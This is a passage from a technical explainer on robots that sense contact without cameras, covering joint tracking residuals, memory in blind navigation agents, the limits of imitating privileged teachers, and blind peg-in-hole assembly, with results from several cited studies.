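Many robots control each joint as if a spring and a damper connected it to the commanded angle. The motor's torque, or turning force, is roughly

$$\tau \approx K_p\,(q^{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

where $q^{\text{des}}$ is the commanded angle, $q$ is the measured angle and $\dot q$ is the joint's speed. $K_p$ is the stiffness of the spring and $K_d$ the strength of the damping. The expression in brackets is the residual.

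Suppose an elbow swings a forearm sideways, so that gravity doesn't load the joint. Let $K_p$ be 40 newton-metres per radian and $K_d$ be 1 newton-metre per radian per second (all the numbers in this example are made up). The policy commands an angle of 0.50 radians, but the hand runs into a heavy box and the joint stops at 0.45. The force on the box follows in three steps:

1. The residual is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees.
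2. The joint has stopped, so the damping term is zero and the torque is 40 × 0.05 = 2 newton-metres.
3. The hand is 40 cm from the elbow and pushes squarely against the box, so the force is 2 / 0.4 = 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water.

A residual doesn't always mean contact, though. A joint turning through empty space at a steady 1 radian per second needs almost no torque, so the two terms in the formula must cancel, which requires a residual of 0.025 radians. That is half the residual the box caused. At half the speed, this false signal is half as large, so moving slowly makes contact easier to detect, as well as gentler.

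Gravity has a similar effect. To hold up a 1 kg forearm whose centre of mass is 20 cm away, the same elbow needs about 2 newton-metres of torque, as much as it needs to press on the box. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of touch and force in robot learning, notes that an accurate model of the arm is needed to separate contact from gravity and inertia. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which uses the gap between command and movement as an input to learned policies, describes the gap as a guide to force in slow contact. In other conditions, the gap also reflects friction, delays and the weight of whatever the robot is carrying.

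Engineers traditionally handle this by calculating the torque that the arm's own motion should require and attributing the rest to contact. They then have to set a threshold for how much unexplained torque counts as a touch. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, points out that this threshold trades sensitivity against reliability. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one misses light touches. A learned policy doesn't need an explicit threshold, because training can adjust how strongly it reacts to different amounts of unexplained torque.

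### Why the policy needs its last command

In the example, the joint sensor reads 0.45 radians and the joint isn't moving. This would be normal if the policy had commanded 0.45, but it commanded 0.50, so something is in the way. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so a policy can't tell them apart without a record of what it commanded.

In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) argue that this record is the key to blind manipulation. They trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, without cameras, touch sensors or force sensors. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the joint angles and speeds, its previous command, and the body's tilt and rotation from an inertial sensor. For tasks that involve objects, it receives the last five sets of these inputs, covering a tenth of a second. The network can compute the residual itself by subtracting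 one input from another.

The team used walking to test how much the previous command helps a policy. In simulation, three kinds of policy had to follow a target speed and withstand pushes. Alongside each policy, the team trained a second network to estimate the body's tilt and motion from the same inputs.

| Inputs besides joint angles and speeds | Survival | Speed error (m/s) | Estimation error |
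|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial sensor and previous command | 96.1% | 0.337 | 0.212 |
| Previous command only | 90.4% | 0.387 | 0.330 |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.441 | 0.406 |

Without the inertial sensor, the previous command made little difference to survival. The gap of 1.3 points is about as large as the variation between training runs. The previous command did improve speed control and the estimates of the body's motion. In one test, all three policies received an identical push, and only the one without the previous command failed to recover.

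This is decent evidence that the previous command carries information about contact, in this case between the feet and the ground. But Bhatt and colleagues report no such comparison for the tasks with objects, so the claim that blind manipulation depends on the previous command is an inference from walking and from the torque formula.

### Why one touch isn't enough

The 2 newton-metre residual at the elbow could come from a force of 5 newtons at the hand, 40 cm away, or from 10 newtons halfway along the forearm.

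A second joint helps. If the arm is straight and the shoulder is 30 cm behind the elbow, a force $F$ at distance $r$ beyond the elbow produces

$$\tau_{\text{elbow}} = F r, \qquad \tau_{\text{shoulder}} = F\,(r + 0.3)$$

The difference between the torques is $0.3F$. If the shoulder torque is 3.5 newton-metres, the force is 5 newtons and the contact is at the hand. If the shoulder torque is 5 newton-metres, the force is 10 newtons and the contact is 20 cm from the elbow. This works only if the arm has a single contact and the direction of the force is known. If the arm touches two things at once, torque readings from two joints aren't enough to tell them apart.

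Real arms have more joints, but the resolution is still coarse. In *UniTac*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate touches anywhere on a robot from its joint sensors alone. It was accurate to within 8.0 cm, about the width of a tuna can, on a Franka arm and 7.2 cm on Spot, a four-legged robot.

Even an exact contact point reveals little about the object. A hand that meets a vertical surface might have found the near side of a large box or the edge of a small one. Pai, Chen and colleagues faced this problem in *TactoFind* with a robot hand that had touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand senses only what it touches, and pressing on an object can move it, so the robot has to explore carefully and combine contacts over time.

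Bhatt and colleagues measured how quickly such information builds up. For each task, they trained a separate network, the state estimator, to work out the object's position from the same tenth of a second of joint data that the policy receives. During training, the simulator supplied the correct answers. Before any contact, the estimate is just the average of all the object's possible starting positions, since nothing in the data favours one over another. It then improves with each informative touch:

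- **Football.** In one episode, the foot first touches the ball after 0.73 seconds. The error drops sharply and is below 2 cm by the time the ball is trapped.
- **Suitcase.** The left hand touches the table after 0.43 seconds, and the estimated height of the suitcase jumps to the right value. Touching the sides of the suitcase then improves the rest of the estimate.
- **Skateboard.** A first touch shows only that part of the board is underfoot. Touching the upturned nose or tail reveals where the board lies along its length. Dragging it reveals which way it points, because it tends to roll along its own axis.

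An error of 2 cm is much smaller than the 8 cm in *UniTac*, but this problem is easier because the estimator only has to find one familiar kind of object, usually touched by the same foot or hand. Bhatt and colleagues don't expect it to work on unfamiliar shapes.

The estimator also doesn't influence the policy in the standard version of the experiment. Its accuracy shows that the joint data contain the object's position, but not that the policy uses it. Feeding the estimates back to the policy didn't consistently improve performance. In football the average fell from 92.9% to 86.5%, mainly because the policy learned slowly in one of the five training runs, although the best run reached 99.3%.

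### Finding a ball, a suitcase and a skateboard by touch

Nobody tells these policies where the object is, so their job is harder in one respect than the Habitat arm's. In football, the ball starts anywhere in a 30 by 40 cm rectangle, and the robot has six seconds to find it and keep a foot on it for a total of more than one second. In the suitcase task, the robot has to find the handle and lift the case with flat plastic rectangles for hands. The case's position, angle and size vary, and so does the table's height. In the skateboard task, the robot has to step onto a board that can roll away and keep both feet on it for two seconds.

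Bhatt and colleagues compared three ways of training. A privileged policy receives the object's true position from the simulator and learns by reinforcement learning. A blind policy learns the same way without that input. A distilled policy is also blind, but it learns by imitating the privileged one. These are the average results in simulation, without feedback from the state estimator:

| Policy | Football | Suitcase lifted | Suitcase tipped over | Skateboard |
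|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 99.8% | 95.5% | 5.6% | 28.1% |
| Blind | 92.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 88.2% |
| Blind, variable stiffness | – | 88.3% | 18.8% | – |
| Distilled | 31.2% | 34.6% | 77.4% | 8.2% |

The blind policies' success rate was only 7 points lower than that of policies given the ball's position. They learned to sweep one foot across the area while wiggling it at the ankle. On contact, they turned towards the ball and tapped it from above to stop it rolling away. This is active search, in which the robot moves in ways that create informative contacts.

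The suitcase needs a gentler touch, because a clumsy one knocks it over. With variable stiffness, the policy can multiply the stiffness and damping of each joint by a number between 0 and 1. Softer joints push less hard for a given residual and produce a larger residual for a given force. In the elbow example, halving the stiffness would double the residual from a 5-newton contact, to 0.1 radians. The policies with fixed stiffness tended to tap the case repeatedly until the hand went into the handle, while the softer ones tended to slide a hand along the side until they felt the handle.

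Variable stiffness reduced tipping by 3.7 points in the versions shown here and by 6.0 points in those that received the estimator's output. It raised success by nearly 5 points without the estimator's output but hardly changed it in the versions that received that output.

Knowing where the skateboard is doesn't make the task harder, despite the privileged policy's low average in the skateboard row. That policy's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points, and its best run reached 95.9%, above the best blind run. Bhatt and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout and draw no conclusion from the low average. The distilled policy's 8.2% is also hard to interpret, because a student can't learn much from a teacher that fails. Football and the suitcase are better evidence on imitation because their teachers were reliable.

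Although the football policies were blind, the network that estimated future reward for PPO during their training received the object's true position. In Habitat 2.0, the reward estimate and the actions were computed from the same inputs. The football policies also trained for about 490 million steps, seven times as many as the blind Habitat arm.

All these success rates come from simulation. The team also ran a policy for each task on a real G1 and released video, including some failures. These demonstrations followed no fixed test protocol, so they show that the skills can transfer to hardware but not how often they work there. Transfer is a concern for this kind of sensing because a given contact produces a different residual if friction or motor behaviour differs from the simulation. To prepare the policies for such differences, the team varied masses, friction and motor strength during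 training.

### Why a teacher that can see doesn't teach searching

Imitating a privileged policy did badly here, although it is a popular way to train robots that have limited sensors. The teacher learns the movements with full information, which is much easier, and Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) note in *To Distill or Decide?* that this approach takes less computation than reinforcement learning without that information.

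The privileged football policy puts its foot straight on the ball. It never sweeps the floor, because it never has to. A student that imitates it therefore gets no examples of searching. Until the student touches something, its inputs are the same wherever the ball is, while the teacher's action is different for each position. If training penalises the squared difference between their actions, the student's best output is the average

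$$a_{\text{student}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,a_{\text{teacher}} \mid h\,\right]$$

where $h$ is what the student has observed. If the ball is equally likely to be 15 cm to the left or 15 cm to the right, the average is to step in between, where there is no ball.

The distilled policies planted the foot near the middle of the range of starting positions and succeeded only when the ball happened to be there. A standard football has a radius of about 11 cm, so if the foot were a single point and always came down on the exact centre of the rectangle, it would land on the ball in about 32% of episodes. The actual success rate was 31.2%, but the match is partly luck, because feet aren't points and the training runs varied widely, with the best reaching 67.7%. With the suitcase, the distilled policies imitated the teacher's direct reach for the handle and usually knocked the case over.

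Bhatt and colleagues used DAgger, an imitation method in which the student acts and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there. This normally helps a student recover from its mistakes. But if the foot is in the wrong place, the teacher still supplies the action of going straight to the ball.

*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) proves a similar result for models that read images. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, and inspecting the image more closely reduces the student's reward by a small amount $c$. A student that always inspects can earn $1 - c$, while one that never does earns at most ½ on average. The teacher already has the close-up, so it never inspects. Imitating it drives the student's probability of inspecting towards zero, even though inspecting would earn more reward. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it rewards the result, so if sweeping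 the floor leads the robot to the ball, sweeping becomes more likely.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) traces the failure of imitation to situations where the true state remains highly uncertain even given all the student's observations. If the observations determine the state, imitation can work well.

A seeing teacher can also help train a student to search if the training is set up differently. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, explain this with a robot that has to find the right one of three doors. The teacher is told the answer, so it never searches. After the student tries door A and fails, the teacher goes to B in some training examples and to C in others, but never back to A. If the student receives its own history of attempts, and learns the range of the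 teacher's actions instead of their average, it will pick B or C. After another failure, it will go to the remaining door.

In one test, a real arm had to pick up a cube with its cameras off, using only joint angles and the position of the gripper. The new method raised the success rate by 40% over ordinary imitation, though the test had only ten trials. After a failed grasp, the new policy kept trying other places, while the ordinary one drifted into movements it had not been trained on.

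So the results in *Blind Dexterity* leave open the possibility that imitation can teach searching. Poddar and colleagues found that DAgger did even worse than plain copying when the student lacked information, and a student with a tenth of a second of history can't record which places it has tried. The short history can't fully explain the student's failure, though, because the blind policies trained by reinforcement learning had the same limit. With Poddar and colleagues' own method, the student can search only by doing things the teacher might do, such as grasping at a possible location. It won't learn a movement the teacher never makes, such as sweeping a foot along the floor, even if finding the object requires it.

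### How much of this signal did the Habitat arm have?

The blind Habitat policy was trained with reinforcement learning, so it could in principle have learned to respond to touch, but it received less information about contact than the G1 did.

| Input | Blind G1 policy | Blind Habitat policy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | yes | yes |
| Joint speeds | yes | not listed |
| Previous command | yes | not listed |
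| Target position | no | yes, at the start of the episode |
| History | last 0.1 seconds | LSTM |

The missing joint speeds probably don't matter much, since an LSTM can learn to compare successive angles. The previous action is more important. Szot and colleagues don't list it among the inputs, so the blind arm probably didn't receive it. The 2021 code might still have included it without the paper mentioning it, because the training algorithm came from *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), whose navigation network did take the previous action as an input.

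Without its previous action as an input, the LSTM can keep only an inexact record of past commands. During training, PPO picks each action at random from a range around the network's output, after the LSTM has finished its calculation. If the network outputs a movement of 1 cm and PPO picks 0.7 cm, the hand falls 3 mm short without touching anything. A light contact would produce much the same joint readings. Giving the policy its previous action would remove the ambiguity.

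The Habitat policy also never receives the joint angles that the solver calculates from its hand commands. The simplest residual it could use is therefore the difference between how far the hand should have moved and how far it did. This difference is a good sign that something is in the way, but it doesn't show whether the hand hit a box or the forearm caught on a shelf. The seven joint angles may help distinguish these cases, because the arm can bend in different ways with the hand in the same place.

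A crude signal might have been enough for Pick. The Habitat arm already has the target's coordinates, so it only needs to detect that it is stuck, back off and try another way in, without working out what it has touched or exactly where. *Blind Dexterity* makes it more plausible that the arm could feel its way, but isn't evidence that the arm did so.

Retraining the blind Habitat policy with its previous action and joint speeds as extra inputs would be a fairly easy way to help test whether the arm relies on touch. If it does, the clearer contact signal should reduce the number of episodes that exceed the force threshold, especially in the fridge and cabinet. If the arm mostly passes above the clutter, the extra inputs should make little difference.

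## What does memory add when an agent cannot see?

When a blind robot arm hits a box, its joint readings change, but soon after it backs away they are the same as if the box weren't there. Unless the policy keeps some record of the contact, the arm may go straight back and hit the box again.

Memory also lets a policy combine information from several contacts. Suppose a wall stands between a robot and its goal, and the wall's only gap is equally likely to be in any of ten places. The robot checks four of them by touch and finds solid wall, so the probability for each of the other six rises from 1/10 to 1/6. If it then returns to where it started, its current readings are the same as before the search. A policy that used only those readings would have to treat all ten places as equally likely again.

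The technical term for these probabilities is a belief. Given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions, the belief assigns each possible state $s$ of the world the probability

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t)$$

A recurrent network such as the Pick policy's LSTM doesn't calculate this belief explicitly, but training can produce something similar. Lambrechts (2022) found in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* that as such networks learned to estimate future reward, their internal states carried more information about the belief for parts of the world relevant to the task and less for the other parts.

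### The first blind navigators in Habitat

Most of the detailed evidence on memory in blind agents comes from navigation. An agent here is a simulated robot together with its policy. In *Habitat*, the paper that introduced the first version of the simulator, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) placed agents in unfamiliar scanned buildings and gave them the coordinates of a goal. An agent could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 cm of the goal. Every agent, including the blind one, received its own exact position.

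These are the success rates after 75 million steps of training, on two collections of buildings:

| Images | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 64% | 42% |
| Colour and depth | 80% | 53% |
| Depth | 89% | 69% |

The blind agents scored lowest of the trained agents and collided most often, and their paths tended to stay close to the walls. They had still learned to do more than head for the goal, since a hand-written rule that did only that succeeded in just 12% of the Matterport3D episodes.

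In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) evaluated new blind agents on the same 1,008 Matterport3D test episodes, and the agents succeeded in 95.1% of them. These agents had trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 scenes and could take 2,000 steps per episode, compared with 500 for the 2019 agents. They also used a different network, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

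The blind agents took longer routes than sighted agents. Their success weighted by path length (SPL), the score that SCT was designed to replace, was 62.9%, compared with 83.0% for an agent with a depth camera. But the blind agents did better than the Bug algorithm, a classic method that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it meets until it can get past. Even when Wijmans and colleagues gave it the better direction to turn at each wall, its SPL was only 46%.

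The learned agents also spent most of each episode near a wall, although the reward favoured short routes. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to the agents being blind in an unknown place. To check, they trained blind agents in a single building with fixed coordinates. Those agents memorised the shortest paths instead of following walls, and failed every episode in new buildings.

### Neurons that register collisions

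The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer collisions from how far they moved. A forward command should move the agent 25 cm, so if it moves less, something is in the way. The tracking residual works the same way, but a real joint makes it noisy.

An agent's memory consists of 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell from these numbers whether the last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98% of the time. With only the ten most important numbers, accuracy was still 96%. The values of those ten numbers fell into four clusters, one for collisions, one for free forward moves, and two for turns.

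Wijmans and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for random guessing, which is a fair baseline only if collisions make up about half the data. If they made up a tenth, always answering "no collision" would be right 90% of the time. The clusters are better evidence that the network had learned to separate collisions from ordinary movement. Switching off the ten neurons would show whether the agent needs them, but they report no such test.

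### A thousand steps of memory

Wijmans and colleagues measured how much of the past their already trained agents used by resetting the LSTM to zero at every step and feeding it only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, success was close to zero. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000, by which time an agent had travelled 89 metres on average.

The test probably exaggerates the need for memory, because the agents had never trained with a shortened history. The hand-written rule from 2019 has no memory, yet it got 12% on the same episodes. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show exactly how much memory the agents use. They also trained new agents with a fixed limit, which did better than agents whose memory was cut after training. But the longest limit they could train with, 256 steps, still fell short of unlimited memory. It seems safe to say that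 hundreds of steps were useful, but the figure of 1,000 is rougher.

### Passing the memory to another agent

If the memory contains something like a map, a second agent should be able to use it. Wijmans and colleagues let one blind agent travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into the second, the probe, which made the same trip. They trained the probe separately, so its training couldn't affect what the first agent stored.

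The probe's SPL was 85.0% with the inherited memory, 22 points above the first agent's. Probes that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower, at about 72%, but still beat the first agent. They did so well partly because probes attempted only the trips that the first agent had completed, and on those trips the first agent's own SPL averaged about 66%. Memory from an untrained network led along the same route was no better than an empty memory.

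Probes did equally well when they travelled from the goal back to the start, so the memory isn't just a list of moves to repeat. The probes also skipped many of the first agent's detours. Wijmans and colleagues checked 216 episodes by hand and found at least one detour in 62% of them, and the detours averaged 8 metres. When they cut off the probe's position sensor, it could still often complete trips of up to 5 metres from memory.

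### Drawing a floor plan from the memory

Wijmans and colleagues then trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. It had to mark the free space within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area free in both the plan and the building}}{\text{area free in either}}$$

The average score was 32.5% in new buildings, compared with 12.5% when the decoder used an untrained agent's memory. Two areas of equal size that overlap by half score 33%, so these maps are rough. Some of the detail comes from general patterns in buildings that the decoder learned. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor.

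The memory was selective. A decoder that estimated the agent's past positions made larger errors on detours than on the rest of the route, which helps explain why the probes skipped the detours.

The results with depth cameras were inconclusive, because the trained agent's memory gave better maps than an untrained agent's on one measure and worse maps on another. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that map-like memory develops only when a task has no easier solution. An agent with a camera can see the next doorway, so it has less need to remember where it has been.

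### Does the finding hold up on other robots?

Like the G1's state estimator, a decoder can't show that the policy uses the information the decoder finds. In *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a policy uses its memory, with a four-legged robot in a maze. The robot walks into a blocked corridor, backs out, and later has to choose the other branch. Its network condenses the history of joint and motion readings into 32 numbers, which are the only record of past contacts that the navigation policy receives.

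In simulation, the robot always chose the open branch. When the team erased the 32 numbers in its memory just before the choice, the robot chose correctly 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they inserted numbers from an episode in which the opposite branch was blocked, it walked into the blocked branch every time. So the policy was acting on a remembered contact, although remembering one blocked branch is much less than having a map. The memory faded, and accuracy fell to 70% after 20 seconds and to chance by 30 seconds.

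An ordinary recurrent network did worse than this purpose-built memory. In simulated mazes with a longer detour, the recurrent network succeeded in 57% of episodes, compared with 95% for the purpose-built memory. On the real robot, which had to get through both kinds of maze, the recurrent network succeeded in 33% of trials, the purpose-built memory in 87%, and a policy that only reacted to the current collision in 7%, with 30 trials each. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, a problem that Wijmans and colleagues' agents never had.

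In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) doubt that standard recurrent networks store locations well. They gave LSTMs and similar networks a series of landmarks, each with a label and a position relative to a moving robot. The networks recalled every label but misplaced the landmarks, especially the early ones. Yang and colleagues argue that the 2023 result depends on contact sensing and doesn't extend to images. The 2023 agents had no contact sensor, but they did have the advantage of receiving their position relative to a fixed starting point, so they didn't have to keep converting old positions as they moved.

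Fixed coordinates may not be enough, though. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) gave an LSTM its position and explicitly trained it to remember the layout of a maze. The robot covered about as much ground as one with a grid-shaped memory, where each cell corresponds to a place. But only the grid memory led to steadily better predictions of the walls, with the error falling from 0.33 to 0.1. The LSTM robot received the heights of the surrounding terrain, so it could explore well without a map, which fits Wijmans and colleagues' suspicion. Training on segments of only 20 steps, compared with 256 in the 2023 work, may also have made it harder for the LSTM to learn to store information for long periods.

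*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) provides some support for the original finding. The agent in that study could sense only the nine maze cells around it. Disrupting the parts of its memory most closely related to its routes halved its success rate and doubled the length of its paths.

### From buildings to a cluttered counter

Like the blind navigators, the Pick policy has an LSTM and receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position, here the exact position of its hand. Because its base stays still, this position doesn't drift as it does for a walking robot. But the policy trained for 70 million steps, about as long as the wall-hugging agents of 2019, and nobody has tested whether map-like memory develops that early.

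Even on an empty counter, the arm needs a little memory because it has no sensor for whether the gripper is holding something. Halfway between the resting position and the target, its inputs can be identical on the way out and on the way back, yet the hand has to move in opposite directions. Repeating the memory-length test on Pick would therefore make sense only up to the grasp. If the arm still reached its target with a memory of a few steps, it probably wasn't relying on a record of earlier contacts.

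The closest experiment with an arm is *ProDapt* (2025), by Pizarro Bejarano, Jones and colleagues. A blind arm had to move its hand across a flat surface, around fixed obstacles, to a goal. Unlike the Pick arm, it had a wrist force sensor, and it learned from human demonstrations. Software stored the hand's position and the surface's direction for each of the last ten distinct contacts.

One simulated obstacle was a short slanted wall that led the hand to a long one. The arm got past it in 80% of trials with the list and in none without it, even when it had the last 5 seconds of readings. Exploring the long wall took longer than that, so the arm lost its readings from the short wall and went round in a loop. With a simpler U-shaped obstacle, the arm escaped in every trial using the last 2 seconds of readings and in 86% of trials using the list. A Pick episode lasts at most 6.7 seconds, so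 the arm would need to remember contacts for only a few seconds.

The Pick arm also has much less time to explore. In Matterport3D validation episodes, a near-perfect navigator needs a median of 90 actions, and the 2023 agents were allowed 2,000, about 22 times as many. The Pick arm is allowed only 2.5 times the steps needed for a straight round trip to a target 60 cm away, which leaves 120 steps for exploring by touch.

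Collisions did little more than slow the navigators down, so following a wall suited them. In Pick, an arm that traced the edge of a shelf to learn its shape could exceed the force threshold before it reached the target. Its memory of where it first touched an object might also go out of date, because a soup can, unlike a wall, moves when the arm pushes it.

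## Does blind skill extend to precise work, new objects and real robots?

The Habitat arm never had to be precise, because the snap grasp works from 15 cm away. Its 78% also comes from a simulator, with types of object it had trained on. Assembly needs much more precision, since the robot has to bring a part to within about a millimetre of the right place. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Antonia Bronars, Younghyo Park and colleagues at MIT trained blind policies for this in simulation, then ran one on a real arm, where it succeeded in 73% of trials.

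### Finding a hole by feel

A seven-joint arm holds a part in a two-fingered gripper and has to fit it to a fixture. There are three tasks:

- push a peg into a matching hole, with 1 to 1.5 mm of clearance on each side;
- slide a gear down a shaft until its teeth mesh with those of one or two other gears;
- turn a nut on a bolt until the thread catches, then a quarter turn further.

Each episode starts with the part touching the fixture, but tilted and out of line. A peg typically starts 1 cm from the centre of its hole. The policy doesn't receive the position of the hole, the shape of the part or how the part sits in the gripper. The unknown grip alone would make an arm that steered by position fail. If the peg tilts by 10 degrees in the gripper, which the training allowed, a tip 8 cm below the fingers moves 1.4 cm to the side, about ten times the clearance.

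So this arm receives less information about its target than the Habitat arm did, but it has a better contact signal. Fifty times a second, it receives its joint angles and speeds, the gripper's position and motion calculated from them, and its previous action. An encoder network condenses the last 0.6 seconds of these readings into 32 numbers. A second network uses those numbers and the latest readings to choose the next joint movement.

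### A reward with only a few milestones

The reward for peg insertion is sparse. The policy earns 1 point when the hole first captures the tip of the peg and 1 point for success, with no reward for getting closer and no penalty for pressing hard. The gear and nut tasks have similar milestones, such as the first time the gears mesh. The discount factor of 0.98 favours speed. At 50 steps a second, a success that comes one second later is worth only 36% as much.

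Rewards this rare give the training algorithm little information about the search itself, so Bronars and colleagues added two aids used only in training. The network that estimates future reward receives the part's true position. The simulator also provides contact labels for 64 points around the peg's bottom edge, marking each as free, touching the plate or inside the hole. A small decoder predicts these labels from the encoder's 32 numbers, and training uses its errors to adjust the encoder.

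The encoder therefore gets a correction at every step, even when there is no reward. Unlike the separate state estimator of Bhatt and colleagues, this decoder helps train part of the policy's own network. But the policy never receives the decoder's predictions, and the robot doesn't need the decoder or any contact sensor after training.

Without the labels, the policies still learned all three tasks, but they took 2.7 times as many steps to reach 90% success with pegs and 5.1 times as many with nuts.

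### Does the arm search, or repeat a motion?

A blind arm could find the hole by sweeping the area in a fixed pattern, without responding to anything it touches. Bronars and colleagues ran three tests to check for this.

The first was to see whether the 32 numbers record the state of contact. The team divided each task into seven stages, such as lifted off the plate, searching, partly in the hole, and stuck. A linear classifier identified the correct stage from the 32 numbers 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 41% to 64% from the latest readings alone and 14% by chance. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the team had used contact labels to explicitly train the encoder to store such information.

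In the second test, the team checked whether the policy uses the information by keeping the latest readings but replacing the 32 numbers with those from another moment. The policy's action changed 1.3 to 3.0 times as much when the numbers came from a different stage (for example, engaged instead of searching) as when they came from the same stage. The exception was searching near the hole versus far from it, where the ratio was about 1. The policy responds to whether the robot is still searching or the peg is already in the hole, but there's no sign that it uses its memory to judge how far away the hole is.

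A memorised routine could in principle pass both tests, if the 32 numbers recorded how far through the routine the arm was. The third test makes that explanation less likely. From the same starting positions, the blind policy moved the peg a median of 37 mm sideways before it was in place, compared with 95 mm for a scripted spiral, even though the spiral was given the peg's orientation and the best starting direction.

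A spiral is slow because it has to cover an area. If its turns are 3 mm apart, twice a clearance of 1.5 mm, then reaching a hole at distance $r = 10$ mm takes roughly

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{3} \approx 105 \text{ mm}$$

A fixed pattern much shorter than this would miss many holes, yet the blind policy succeeded in 99.4% of episodes with familiar pegs. Tilting the peg may explain part of the policy's shorter search, because the lower corner of a tilted peg can drop into the hole before the whole peg lines up. The spiral search did not tilt the peg, so a scripted search with a tilted peg would be a fairer comparison.

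Joint sensing doesn't always lead to a search. In *No Eyes, No Problem*, Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a real robot hand to rotate two Baoding balls (exercise balls that people roll around in the palm). With joint sensing alone, the hand averaged 4.4 full rotations before it dropped a ball. Playing back a recorded motion gave 1.7, and a policy that also had simple touch sensors reached 34.75. The touch policy also had more varied training, but when the team switched off its touch inputs, it reached only 5.0.

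Deshmukh and colleagues also ran the joint-sensing policy with no balls in the hand, and the fingers moved much as before. This is close to the paired-episode test that nobody has run on the Habitat arm, and it suggests that the policy was mostly repeating a learned cycle, probably because each ball weighs only 55 grams and barely resists a finger. A fixture pushes back as hard as the arm presses, so contact with it shows up much more clearly in the joint readings.

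### Unfamiliar parts, with and without a camera

To find out what a camera would add, Bronars and colleagues trained visual policies on the same tasks with the same reward. A camera on the wrist supplied colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, over the same 0.6 seconds. The visual policies received no joint readings. The team then tested both kinds of policy in simulation on parts outside the training range. These are the success rates in percent:

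| Parts | Peg, blind | Peg, visual | Gear, blind | Gear, visual | Nut, blind | Nut, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99.4 | 97.2 | >99.9 | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Tighter fit | 93.8 | 54.1 | >99.9 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| Size slightly outside training | 97.1 | 57.7 | >99.9 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 25.5 |
| Size far outside training | 91.9 | 16.4 | >99.9 | 90.2 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| New shape | 36.2 | 3.9 | >99.9 | 87.9 | 99.7 | 57.1 |

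On familiar parts, the camera mainly made the robot faster. The visual policy inserted a peg in a median of 0.44 seconds, versus 0.80 for the blind one, and threaded a nut in 0.64 seconds, versus 0.76. With gears, the blind policy was slightly faster (0.58 seconds versus 0.64), perhaps because the gear in the gripper hid the shaft from the camera.

On unfamiliar parts, the blind policies nearly always did better than the visual ones, often by a wide margin. A larger nut fills more of the image, and its edges appear in places where the visual policy has never had to process them. A thread that catches produces much the same signal at the joints whether the nut is large or small.

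However, contact depends on shape to some extent. All the training pegs had the outline of a running track, a rectangle with rounded ends. On pegs shaped like irregular polygons, which typically had about half the area of a matching training peg, the blind policy succeeded in only 36.2% of episodes.

The visual policies may have done badly partly because their images had such low resolution. If an image covers a patch 13 cm wide, each pixel is 2 mm across, more than the clearance around the peg. The tighter pegs looked almost the same as the training pegs, so an unfamiliar appearance probably doesn't explain why visual success fell from 97.2% to 54.1%. More likely, the policy couldn't place the peg precisely enough, and without joint readings it had no direct way to detect a jam.

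The comparison includes no policy with both a camera and joint sensors, although a sighted robot would normally have both. The results show that joint sensing generalised better than a low-resolution camera alone, but they don't show that it generalises better than vision in general. Other researchers are working on stronger visual systems. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026), for example, addresses how to insert unseen parts using only images from a wrist camera.

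### From simulation to a real arm

For the real robot, Bronars and colleagues trained a peg policy on a wider range of shapes, including irregular polygons. Once the policy had learned the task, they added a penalty for high joint speeds and torques, then ran it on a real arm without further training. Each trial started with the peg touching the fixture near the hole, at a random position and tilt, and the arm had 20 seconds to insert it.

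The policy succeeded in 173 of 237 trials, or 73%. Its success rate ranged from 73% to 80% on the five pegs within its training range, and was 66% on a peg with only 0.5 mm of clearance, 66% on an unusually large peg and 72% on one with a taller handle. With about 30 trials per peg, these differences could be due to chance.

Even 73% is impressive for an arm with no camera or force sensor, but something else has to bring the peg to within a few centimetres of the hole first, and the policy can't recover if the peg slips out of the gripper. The gear and nut policies ran only in simulation.

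The success on hardware depends on how joint readings differ from images. Robotics researchers call the differences between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists both realistic images and the physics of contact among the remaining difficulties. Let $s$ be the true state, $a$ an action, $s'$ the state that follows and $o$ a sensor reading. A policy can meet two kinds of mismatch:

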